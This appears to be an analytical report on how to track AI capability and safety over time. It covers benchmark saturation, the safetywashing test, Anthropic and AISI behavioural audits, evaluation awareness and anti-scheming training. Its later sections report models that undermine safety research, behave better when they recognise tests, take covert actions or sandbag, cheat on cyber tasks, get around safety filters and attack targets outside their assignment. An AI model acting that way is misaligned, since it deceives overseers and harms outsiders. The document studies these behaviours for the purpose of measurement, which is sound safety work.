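The case for retiring SWE-bench Verified is strong if the aim is to compare the newest models. The top three on Vals AI's list scored 97.0, 96.4 and 96.2%. The gap between first and third is four tasks out of 500, about the standard error of a single score. Vals has stopped testing new models on it. Continuing to report these scores could mislead readers, who may mistake flat scores for a slowdown in AI progress when the benchmark has no harder tasks left.

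Switching to a successor means losing a series that covers two years of rapid change. The successor starts with no history, and as the earlier examples showed, half a year of data is weak evidence about the rate of progress. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro about five months after recommending it. If evaluators switch benchmarks every year, they will never have a window long enough to detect a change of trend.

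A benchmark often doesn't need to be retired if its only problem is faulty tasks. If evaluators have kept each model's result on each task, they can remove the 82 faulty tasks from SWE-bench Verified and recalculate every old score on the other 418 without rerunning any models. The people who review the tasks shouldn't know which models failed them, and they should also review tasks that models passed. Correcting a task takes more work than removing it, because every model has to attempt it again.

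Neither method corrects for contamination, because nobody knows which answers a model has memorized. The remedy is to write new, private tasks of the same kind and compare scores on the old and new tasks. When the harness changes, evaluators need to rerun earlier models or start a new series. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench harness in February 2026, so Epoch re-evaluated key models and now shows only results from the new harness by default.

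If a benchmark must be retired, evaluators can keep its past results comparable with new ones by running the same models on it and its successor for a while. They need to do this before developers withdraw the older models and before the old benchmark saturates, because models that all score 97% on it give almost no information about how lower scores on the two benchmarks compare.

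## Safety benchmarks that rise with general capability

Keeping a benchmark's tasks and harness fixed makes its scores comparable, but it doesn't establish what they measure. If a new model makes fewer false claims than its predecessor, the developer can report progress on safety even if the model simply knows more. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this practice in *Safetywashing* and proposed a test to find the benchmarks that allow it. Some of these researchers had built benchmarks in the study, including ETHICS, which did badly on the test, and HarmBench, which did well.

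### The safetywashing test

The test begins by giving every model a capability score. Ren and colleagues took the models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K, and rescaled the scores on each benchmark to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most between models, and used this sum as the capability score. It captures 71% of the variation among the study's 26 chat models and 78% among its 27 base models, which developers have not yet trained to hold conversations. The capability score serves the same purpose as Epoch's capabilities index but is simpler to calculate.

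The study then ranks the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with safety scored so that higher means safer. Spearman's correlation compares the two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capability is hardly distinct from them. The study treats correlations below 0.40 as low.

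| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answers questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| HarmBench, one category of direct requests | does not comply with harmful requests | 0.07 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
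| Sycophancy | does not repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.89 |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were highly correlated with capability, but that share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. The study includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (correlation 0.78), and Chatbot Arena (0.62), though developers now mostly report both as evidence of capability.

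WMDP has a strong negative correlation with general capability (−0.89) because the researchers inverted its accuracy, so a model that knows more of the dangerous material gets a lower safety score. More capable models know more of this material about as regularly as they do better on QuALITY. Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP is hard to use for safetywashing, since ordinary progress makes the score worse. But a WMDP series would still mostly track general capability, with scores falling as capability rises. The informative models are those that depart from this pattern, perhaps because the developer removed the knowledge or trained the model to refuse.

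Those two explanations are easy to confuse. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 WMDP questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It refused to answer 666 of them, which they counted as wrong. However much the model knew, its accuracy could not exceed 33.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Sometimes a different scoring rule removes the link with capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, mixes calibration with accuracy:

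Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. A lower Brier score is better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is always 85% confident but right 95% of the time is less well calibrated, yet its Brier score is 0.06. Across the chat models, Brier scores on MMLU correlate with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure based on the first term alone correlates at only 0.20.

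### What a high correlation implies

An improvement in a safety property is real even if it comes from greater general capability. People who rely on a model for medical information benefit if it repeats fewer misconceptions, whether the cause is a new safety technique or a larger training run. TruthfulQA can therefore help measure whether models have become more truthful. It can't show whether safety research contributed, because scores would probably have risen without it. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable models may improve on such properties, and argue that safety researchers should therefore work on problems that will persist as models grow. They also warn that overall risk can rise at the same time, since the models that avoid misconceptions also have more knowledge of weapons.

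Nor does a low correlation make a benchmark good, as the study acknowledges. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero. Measurement error weakens any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning how strongly each would correlate with a repetition of itself. If a safety property follows capability at 0.80 but the benchmark has a reliability of only 0.25, the observed correlation is 0.40 even with a perfect capability score. By the study's threshold, the noise alone would bring the benchmark to the edge of the low range.

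### Two measures that rise over time

Safety and capability scores may also correlate only because both rise over time, the same problem as with Epoch's index and METR's time horizon. Each year, developers might train more capable models and, separately, spend more on safety training. In the following invented example, four models appear in each of three years.

| Release year | Capability of the four models | Safety of the same models, in the same order | Rank correlation |
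|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40, 42, 44, 46 | 52, 56, 50, 54 | 0 |
| 2025 | 50, 52, 54, 56 | 62, 66, 60, 64 | 0 |
| 2026 | 60, 62, 64, 66 | 72, 76, 70, 74 | 0 |
| All years | 12 models | 12 models | 0.90 |

Among 2025 models, capability does not predict which model is safer, but an analyst who pooled all the years would conclude that the safety benchmark measures capability.

A real link between capability and safety is harder to see among models from the same year, because they differ less in capability. Suppose each point of capability added one point of safety, and the safety scores had as much random scatter as capability varies within a year. The expected correlation would then be about 0.97 across all years but only 0.7 within one. With only twelve models, an observed within-year correlation of 0 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.6 to 0.6, even when the years are combined.

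Shared time trends probably explain little of the 2024 results. All 26 chat models came out within about a year, and they differ widely in size. Eight belong to Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family, which ranges from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters and came out over three months. Their capability scores run from −7.6 to 2.5, which covers most of the full sample's range. This is close to an experiment that varies capability while holding the release date fixed.

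Models from one family are not independent observations. Even with 26 independent models, a correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.7. The test can identify extreme cases such as QuALITY and WMDP, but it can't reliably sort the benchmarks in the middle.

### Different models, different correlations

The correlation with capability also depends on the type of model. On HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks, it is −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. On the ambiguous questions of BBQ, a test of social bias, it is 0.31 among base models and −0.37 among chat models.

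Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that such correlations changed as they added models. They examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents and measured capability by MMLU and GPQA. In one of the four, R-Judge, a model decides whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. The share of harmless recordings that a model correctly recognised as harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with its MMLU score among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among 20 models.

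The correlation between two of the safety benchmarks was just as unstable. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless recordings seemed to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was close to zero (0.02). Wang, Han and colleagues repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, and a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. That is about the share expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

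They also used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Among the first 21 models tested, more capable models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44), but the correlation shrank to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40. Chance could explain the change (95% interval −0.25 to 0.78), so it doesn't establish that newer models broke the pattern.

Their comparison of developers is more useful for the safetywashing argument. After they adjusted for capability, the company that built a model accounted for about 34% of the variation in the blackmail and leaking results, and 57% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Each company contributed only a few models, and MMLU and GPQA may miss abilities that matter for agents. Still, models with similar capability scores can differ considerably in safety, so these tests seem to measure something that developers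 influence in ways other than raising capability.

### Later replications

Desai and colleagues repeated part of the 2024 analysis on a larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of those benchmarks for most comparisons. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark. The average difference in correlation was only 0.04, so this weakly confirms the earlier result. The difference was 0.04 among models released before October 2024 and 0.06 among later ones, which suggests that the result doesn't come only from comparing old models with new ones. Each group still spans many months, so some shared trend over time may remain.

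BBQ is the clearest case. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ followed scores on the reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on the other bias benchmarks.

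Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject also agreed less with one another than capability benchmarks did, and the gap was wider among newer models. How similarly two benchmarks ranked models was better predicted by whether they used an AI judge than by whether they claimed to measure the same thing. Safety may consist of several unrelated properties, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. But an index that averages the benchmarks could rise or fall depending on which ones it includes.

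*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) suggests that safety does not rise automatically with capability. It tests 15 models on scenarios about human rights in people's lives and scores capability separately from avoiding physical and social harm. From Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8, capability rose by 0.71 points while the harm-avoidance score fell by 0.09. From Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, capability rose by 0.61 and harm avoidance by 0.11. These are only a few comparisons, but each is between models from the same developer, which removes many other differences. No model averaged above 3.08 on harm avoidance, while the best score for tone was 4.76, so a series on this benchmark would have room to rise.

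### Which safety scores are available as a series

Developers publish few safety scores from which to build a benchmark series. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, finds that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks but few report results on responsible-AI benchmarks. According to AI News, only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks the index tracks, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the documents that describe a model, and found technical categories in over 90% of them but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half.

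Desai and colleagues list the benchmarks reported in ten commercial releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Eight of the releases included MMLU or its harder version. BBQ was the only safety benchmark that more than one developer used. OpenAI reported it for GPT-5, and Anthropic reported it for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The list seems to cover only benchmarks from Desai and colleagues' own study, so it may omit others. On this evidence, BBQ is the closest to a safety series shared by several developers, but the accuracy score they report mostly follows reasoning ability.

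Developers also publish their own behavioural tests in system cards, but these differ between companies. An outside organisation that runs the same tests on every company's models would be a better source for comparisons. Stanford HAI covers two suites of this kind, HELM Safety and AILuminate. Desai and colleagues have released the model answers and scores from their work, so others can extend that dataset without starting again.

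Someone also has to maintain the benchmarks. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. The developers wanted their benchmarks to measure progress and hold companies to account, but often didn't know whether anybody used them. Only one regularly updated his benchmark, and he estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published because he expected models to train on it. The other four had made no updates since publication and planned none. One of these four had intended to update his, but lost the incentive when he heard nothing about whether others had adopted it.

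Industry participants said their safety evaluations relied on deliberate attacks, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. Those evaluations change constantly, which keeps them relevant but makes results from different years hard to compare. An abandoned public benchmark keeps the same questions, but it becomes less relevant as people find new ways to cause harm, and models may learn its answers. Five interviews, mostly arranged through the researchers' contacts and social media, are too few to establish how common these practices are. If one of five sampled developers maintained a benchmark, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 1% to 72%.

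### Requirements for a safety series

Anyone starting a safety series should first state which property it is meant to track and check that a model can't score well without having it. R-Judge's official score fails this check. It combines the share of unsafe recordings a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the recordings is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so such a model scores 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang, Han and colleagues tested. AgentHarm has a similar weakness because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B got the highest score of 18 models despite being one of the least capable, and the score alone doesn't distinguish its refusals from its failed attempts.

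A series that measures how often models refuse harmful requests needs a second series that measures how often they refuse harmless ones. In the study by Desai and colleagues, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. With only the first series, a developer can improve a model's results by making it refuse more requests of both kinds, which makes it less useful.

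Capability can then be taken into account by fitting a line to earlier models and calculating

unexplained safety = safety score − (a + b × capability score)

Suppose earlier models follow the line safety = 20 + 0.8 × capability. A new model raises capability from 60 to 70 and safety from 68 to 78. The line predicts 76, so eight of the ten points are what greater capability would normally bring, and two are unexplained. The calculation is least certain for record-setting models, because it extends the line beyond the data. It can also hide the effect of safety work, because if developers have always given their more capable models more safety training, the line already includes part of that effect.

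A two-point difference may also be noise. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two models has a standard error of 2.8 points after one run each and 0.9 after ten. Wang, Han and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, so they could not measure this variation. To be comparable, runs must also use the same questions, settings and judge. Desai and colleagues had to use a different judge when the one specified for a benchmark was unavailable. This made little difference to the correlations they checked, but a stricter judge could lower every new score in a series. Evaluators should therefore choose a judging model they can download and keep, and rescore earlier models' stored answers if they have to replace it.

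## Rates of misbehaviour across successive models

The behavioural tests in developers' system cards measure how often a model deceives users, oversteps instructions or helps with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published on 22 September, reported that the new model had the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioural audit. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. These statements can both be true, because the audit measures behaviour in simulated scenarios, while the incidents made Anthropic less certain how its models behave elsewhere.

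### Anthropic's automated audit

Anthropic introduced its auditing agent in the 2025 system card for Claude 4. An investigator model tests another model in a simulated scenario by writing the user's messages and inventing tool results, and it can rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen kinds of behaviour. For harmful behaviours, 1 is the best score and 10 is the worst. Anthropic publishes the average over all scenarios.

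The audit has changed with almost every card. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, in autumn 2025, Anthropic filtered the scenarios for realism. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it tried out scenarios in which the model operates a graphical desktop. The table covers the audit in three later cards. The details for Mythos Preview come from two third-party summaries of its card, *Automated Behavioral Audit* and *Section 4a*. The number of scenarios for Opus 5.5 comes from Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*.

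| Model tested | Scenarios | New in this audit | Earlier models in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | about 1,150 | real computer tools in an isolated environment | Opus 4.6 and others |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | about 1,600 | scores for bypassing human approval, security shortcuts and condescension | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | about 2,000 | longer tasks, impossible tasks, scenarios modelled on real incidents | recent Claude models |

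Comparisons within one system card are fairly sound. For the Opus 5 *System Card* (2026), Anthropic put each of the four models through about 3,200 sessions, two per scenario. Mythos and a version of Opus 4.8 without safety training acted as investigators, and Mythos 5 was the judge. Opus 5 scored better than the other three models on overall misaligned behaviour and on cooperation with misuse, but it ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5 did.

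Scores from different cards are not comparable. The judge scores every transcript on every kind of behaviour, even those that could hardly occur in it, so the averages depend on the mix of scenarios. Suppose a model averages 1.5 for fraud over 1,600 scenarios, and Anthropic adds 400 in which fraud never comes up. The average drops to 1.4 although the model hasn't changed. Adding impossible tasks, which tempt a model to cheat, could raise other scores. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models with one another.

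An analyst could link the results in two cards through a model that appears in both, as with two editions of a benchmark. But all four models in the July audit are newer than the Mythos Preview card, so the two audits share no model. Linking them would take at least one card from the months between, and each link adds error.

The averages are also close to 1, the best possible score. Mythos Preview averaged about 1.05 for cooperation with misuse. Over 2,300 sessions, that average could come from 13 sessions with the worst possible score or from 115 sessions with a 2, with a 1 in all the rest. Those two outcomes are very different for safety, so a further drop to 1.03 would be hard to interpret without the distribution of scores.

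### Tests built from older models' failures

Some of the scenarios in the Opus 5 audit continue real sessions in which a model had behaved recklessly or destructively. This makes the audit more relevant, but it favours new models, just as a benchmark built from one model's failures favours its rivals. Anthropic reruns the older models on the same scenarios, which corrects for failures that happened by chance but not for weaknesses specific to those models.

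The same bias may affect Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads during a task. In the coding version, an automated attacker refines its attacks against an earlier set of models, then uses them on the newest ones. The attacks succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. Opus 5 is probably more robust, but if the earlier set included Opus 4.8, part of the gap exists because the attacks were refined against that model.

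Series within a single system card can also move in opposite directions. Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared, in tests of coding and computer use without the usual safeguards. The audit also normally measures the model alone, whereas customers use it with filters that can pass a request to an older model. With those filters on, Opus 5 scored slightly worse on some measures because Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests. Anthropic still considers the whole system safer, since Opus 4.8 is less able to give serious help with misuse.

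AISI's contribution to the Opus 5 card is closer to a proper series, because AISI reran its tests on four earlier models. In one test, the model starts partway through a task in which it appears to have already begun undermining AI safety research, and AISI counts how often it actively continues. AISI also measured how well each model could tell real usage data from synthetic copies, a test on which guessing would score 50%.

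| Model, in order of release | Continued to undermine the research | Told real data from synthetic copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.7% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.8% | 86% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13.6% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1% | 95% |

The rate of misbehaviour rose eightfold from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, then fell to nearly zero with Opus 5 a few weeks later, so the trend an analyst reports depends on whether the window includes Opus 5. Sampling error doesn't explain the swing, since Opus 5 had 2 cases in 1,482, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.5%. Models released by the same company within weeks of each other can evidently differ a great deal, so a straight line through five of them would mean little.

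### Better conduct or better recognition of tests

The last column of the table suggests another explanation for low rates. A model with evaluation awareness may behave well because it recognises the test. If a is the share of tests that a model recognises, then

measured rate = a × (rate in recognised tests) + (1 − a) × (rate in unrecognised tests)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises and 10% of those it doesn't. If its successor has the same two rates but recognises 70% of tests instead of 20%, the overall measured rate falls from 8.4% to 4.4%. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, both models would misbehave 10% of the time.

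Anthropic had evidence of such a difference in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Sonnet 4.5 voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes the system card, in which Anthropic wrote that the model generally behaved "unusually well" after noticing. Earlier system cards had given results for three families of extreme scenarios, one of them about blackmail, but Anthropic did not report the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5, interrupting the series. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model often recognised the scenarios, and that the company no longer trusted the results to represent behaviour in similar real situations.

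With Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested the effect directly by suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated. According to the card, as quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, and had little effect on other evaluations. This experiment is better evidence than comparing transcripts with and without stated suspicions, because extreme scenarios are more likely to make a model suspicious and may also change its behaviour for other reasons. But suppressing these representations may alter others, and may not remove all awareness of being evaluated.

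METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment tests were. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened them, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

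Counting how often models write that they suspect a test is an unreliable way to track their awareness of being tested over time. Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often in the audit than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Yet in AISI's tests it was the best of five models at telling real data from copies. Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one task, Opus 5 counted a receipt twice while auditing expenses. Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the translated activity included the thought that a grader might be lenient. The translations are a model's output and may be wrong, so a single example is weak evidence.

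cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects figures from a larger exercise of this kind. Anthropic counted the audit transcripts in which the model seemed internally to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a substantive choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These figures are well above the 13% for Sonnet 4.5, but the two measures can't form one series, because the older one counts only what the model wrote.

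The formula gives a rough limit on how much this rise could make the newer models look better than they are. Suppose models never misbehave when recognition affects their choices, and their behaviour in all other transcripts stays the same. An increase from 32 to 36% would then lower the measured rate by 6%, and an increase to 43% would lower it by 16%. A much larger improvement would need another explanation, provided the tool finds most cases of recognition. cheema complains that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 leaves even the prevalence unclear and offers almost no estimate of how awareness changes behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes among the limitations of its analysis.

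Recognition doesn't always lead to good behaviour, however. Mythos 5 was second best at telling real data from copies but had by far the highest rate of undermining research. A model that identifies its surroundings as simulated may also act as if nothing it does there matters, and the test would then overstate its misbehaviour.

### A training experiment on covert actions

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to separate how models behave from whether they recognise a test in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means secretly pursuing aims that a model's developers or users didn't intend. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to consult written principles against covert action before acting. They then measured covert actions, such as hiding a broken rule or deliberately doing badly on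 a test, in 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be being tested. In a separate experimental run, the rate of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The increase can't be subtracted from the fall in covert actions, which was measured in a different run, but it shows that awareness can grow considerably during training.

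The researchers intervened in the models' reasoning to find out whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour. Models that believed they were in a test took fewer covert actions, and models that believed they weren't took more. This is causal evidence, which a correlation between suspicion and good behaviour couldn't provide. The researchers concluded that awareness might explain part of the improvement, but they could not say how much.

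The share of tests that o3 mentioned recognising rose from 2% to 20.6%, which is too small an increase to explain the fall in its misbehaviour rate from 13% to 0.4%. If o3 behaved perfectly in every test it recognised and exactly as before in the rest, that increase would lower the rate only to about 10.5%. To reach 0.4%, it would have to recognise at least 97% of the tests. So either the training changed the model's conduct or the model recognised far more tests than it mentioned. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because AISI found that recent models can reliably distinguish its evaluations from real use when asked.

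The method also depends on the model's written reasoning reflecting how it reaches its decisions. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than earlier models, meaning that an observer can infer less about its behaviour from that reasoning. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says its results underline the need for audits that look beyond the reasoning. The same problem affects the awareness series. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reports metagaming, its term for a model's reasoning about how people grade, reward or monitor it, and emphasises in a revision that the measure includes only what the model writes down. If a new model writes down less of what influences it, measured metagaming will fall even if the model thinks about graders as much as before.

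### Astra and Sol in two tests

OpenAI says Astra is much less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office environments. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports one of OpenAI's comparisons, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

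AISI published the opposite ranking on 28 September. In its test, Astra completed an unrequested harmful action against targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The runs were simulated, so the actions affected no real person or organisation. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often customers would see such behaviour.

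The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if AISI had made only 48 runs with each model, a number that fits both percentages, two models with the same underlying rate of misbehaviour would differ by this much about 0.6% of the time.

Ability may explain some of the difference. A model's rate of completed actions is its attempt rate multiplied by its success rate. AISI would have obtained the same two figures if both models had made an attempt in 35% of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 83% of its attempts and Sol in 18%. Astra would then be more dangerous in this situation without being more willing to act. But AISI's summary describes the activity itself as more frequent than with earlier OpenAI models, which suggests that Astra also tried more often.

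Both rankings could be correct for their own tests. Astra may respect an explicit boundary better than Sol and still be more likely to harm outsiders when a difficult task gives it the opportunity. OpenAI chose which comparisons to include in its announcement, and AISI tested a situation where it thought misbehaviour might occur. Neither set of tasks is a random sample of what people ask Astra to do, so averaging the two results would not give Astra's true rate of misbehaviour.

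A different AISI series suggests little change over several releases. The Decoder reports how often models cheated on the institute's cyber tasks, each of which has rules and an intended route to the solution. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. If AISI ran the later models about as often, the difference between any two rates would have a standard error of about 2 points, and none of these changes would be statistically significant. Sol's misbehaviour rates in three tests of whether it keeps to its limits are 48%, 12.6% and 6.3%. A claim that models misbehave more or less often than a year ago is therefore incomplete without the name of the test.

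### Counting incidents by date

Incidents outside simulations avoid the question of whether a model recognised a test scenario, but they are hard to count. In May 2026, a Gemini model was involved in an intrusion that was confirmed only in September. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal, and the public learned of it in September. Between 25 and 28 July, models in an AISI cyber evaluation acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI disclosed this on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

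| Month of 2026 | Incidents by date of event | Incidents by date of disclosure or confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| May | 1 | 0 |
| June | 1 | 0 |
| July | 1 | 0 |
| August | 0 | 1 |
| September | 0 | 2 |

These three cases are not a complete list, but they show that the apparent trend depends on whether incidents are dated by disclosure or by occurrence. Incidents seem to accelerate from August when dated by disclosure, but happen once a month and then stop when dated by occurrence. The apparent stop is no more reliable than the acceleration. These incidents took between one week and about four months to be disclosed, so others from August and September may still have been undisclosed at the end of September.

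Event dates are the right basis for a trend in behaviour, as long as the analyst corrects the recent months. If delays have been stable, then

estimated incidents = known incidents / share that normally becomes public in the time elapsed

Suppose a fifth of incidents become public within a month and four fifths within four months. Two known incidents from last month and eight from four months ago would then each imply a true total of about ten, so the rate would be steady. This correction is very imprecise for the latest month, because two known incidents are compatible with any true total from 2 to about 33. It also fails if disclosure habits change. On the day of AISI's announcement, OpenAI disclosed another case, found by its testing partner Irregular. When one disclosure prompts other organisations to search their records, old incidents can become public together and look like a sudden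 rise in misbehaviour.

The count also depends on what is treated as one incident. AISI documented 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol, but its researchers told Axios that these came from a few connected behaviours. The table above lists them as one incident. Counting each action separately would give 19 events in July and one in each of the two months before.

AISI did report the total number of runs, which was 122 with seven models on two simulated networks. One run can contain several actions, so the 19 actions could have come from as few as 2 runs (1.6%), one for each of the two models involved, or as many as 19 (15.6%). The 17 actions by Mythos 5 could all have occurred in one long run, so comparing them with the other model's 2 does not show that Mythos 5 was eight times as likely to misbehave.

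Even a correct rate would apply only to the conditions of the test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as Willison points out, and disabled the developers' cyber filters. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but didn't explicitly state how they could use the open internet. AISI lists this as a possible contributing cause. The same models would probably cause fewer incidents in a later evaluation with clearer instructions.

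For incidents in ordinary use, the expected count is

reported incidents = number of runs × rate per run × chance that someone detects and reports a case

The number of incidents depends on how much the models are used and how often they misbehave, but only the rate of misbehaviour describes the models' behaviour. In its internal monitoring of Opus 5, Anthropic found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, about as often as with Mythos 5. At exactly 0.01%, a million completions would contain 100 such attempts and ten million would contain 1,000. If use of AI agents grows tenfold in a year, incidents can multiply even as each run becomes safer.

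Detection can change just as much. Anthropic automatically screened 15% of the transcripts from Opus 5's reinforcement learning. If it screened 30% for the next model, it should find twice as many problems in a training run of the same size, even if the two models behaved identically. Better monitoring can therefore make a model look worse, while a company that stopped monitoring would find no problems at all. To compare two models, an analyst needs the number of runs, the share screened, and an estimate of how many planted or known cases the monitoring catches.

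## Fixing the series and the window in advance

An analyst who chooses the test, the models and the dates after seeing the scores can bias the result without meaning to. Zhu (2026) fixed several of these choices in advance in *The Price of Intelligence*, a study of how fast AI services are getting cheaper. In the first version, from August 2026, the price of a completed task had stopped falling over the window chosen by a pre-stated rule, but it was falling steeply over a longer window.

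### A price trend that changed sign

Statistical agencies usually follow the price of each software product from month to month. That misses most of what happens in AI, where companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. Zhu therefore used a hedonic index, which holds quality constant:

log price = α + β × capability + month effect

Capability is measured on a scale fitted to 64 benchmarks, much like Epoch's index. β is the increase in log price for each additional unit of capability, and the month effects track the price of constant quality. If β is 0.5 and every model on sale were replaced by an equally priced model that was one unit more capable, the index would fall by 39%, while an index that follows the prices of existing products would not change.

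Companies charge by the token, but buyers want completed tasks, and reasoning models use many tokens per task. A second index therefore multiplies each model's price per token by the number of tokens it needs to complete a fixed set of tasks.

To calculate either index, Zhu fitted the equation to several consecutive months, kept the latest monthly change, then moved forward a month and repeated this. A longer rolling window needs more months of data before it gives a first result. The rule was to use the longest window that left the two indices at least 12 monthly values in common. This gave a window of seven months.

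| Rolling window | Price per token, yearly change | Price per task, yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (selected by the rule) | −40% | +60% |
| 13 months | −52% | −60% |

The 13-month window left only five monthly changes in the task price, from March to August 2026, while the 7-month window left eleven, starting in September 2025. The two rows therefore differ in period as well as method. Without the rule, an author could have published a result of either sign and given a respectable reason for the choice.

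Even on the selected window, the 95% interval for the task price ran from a fall of 36% a year to a fourfold rise. Zhu therefore claimed only that task prices had fallen more slowly than token prices. Both indices use the same list prices, so subtracting one from the other cancels some of their errors. The gap was 0.98 a year in logarithms (interval 0.02 to 1.95). Two simpler calculations ignored the shared errors, and their intervals included zero.

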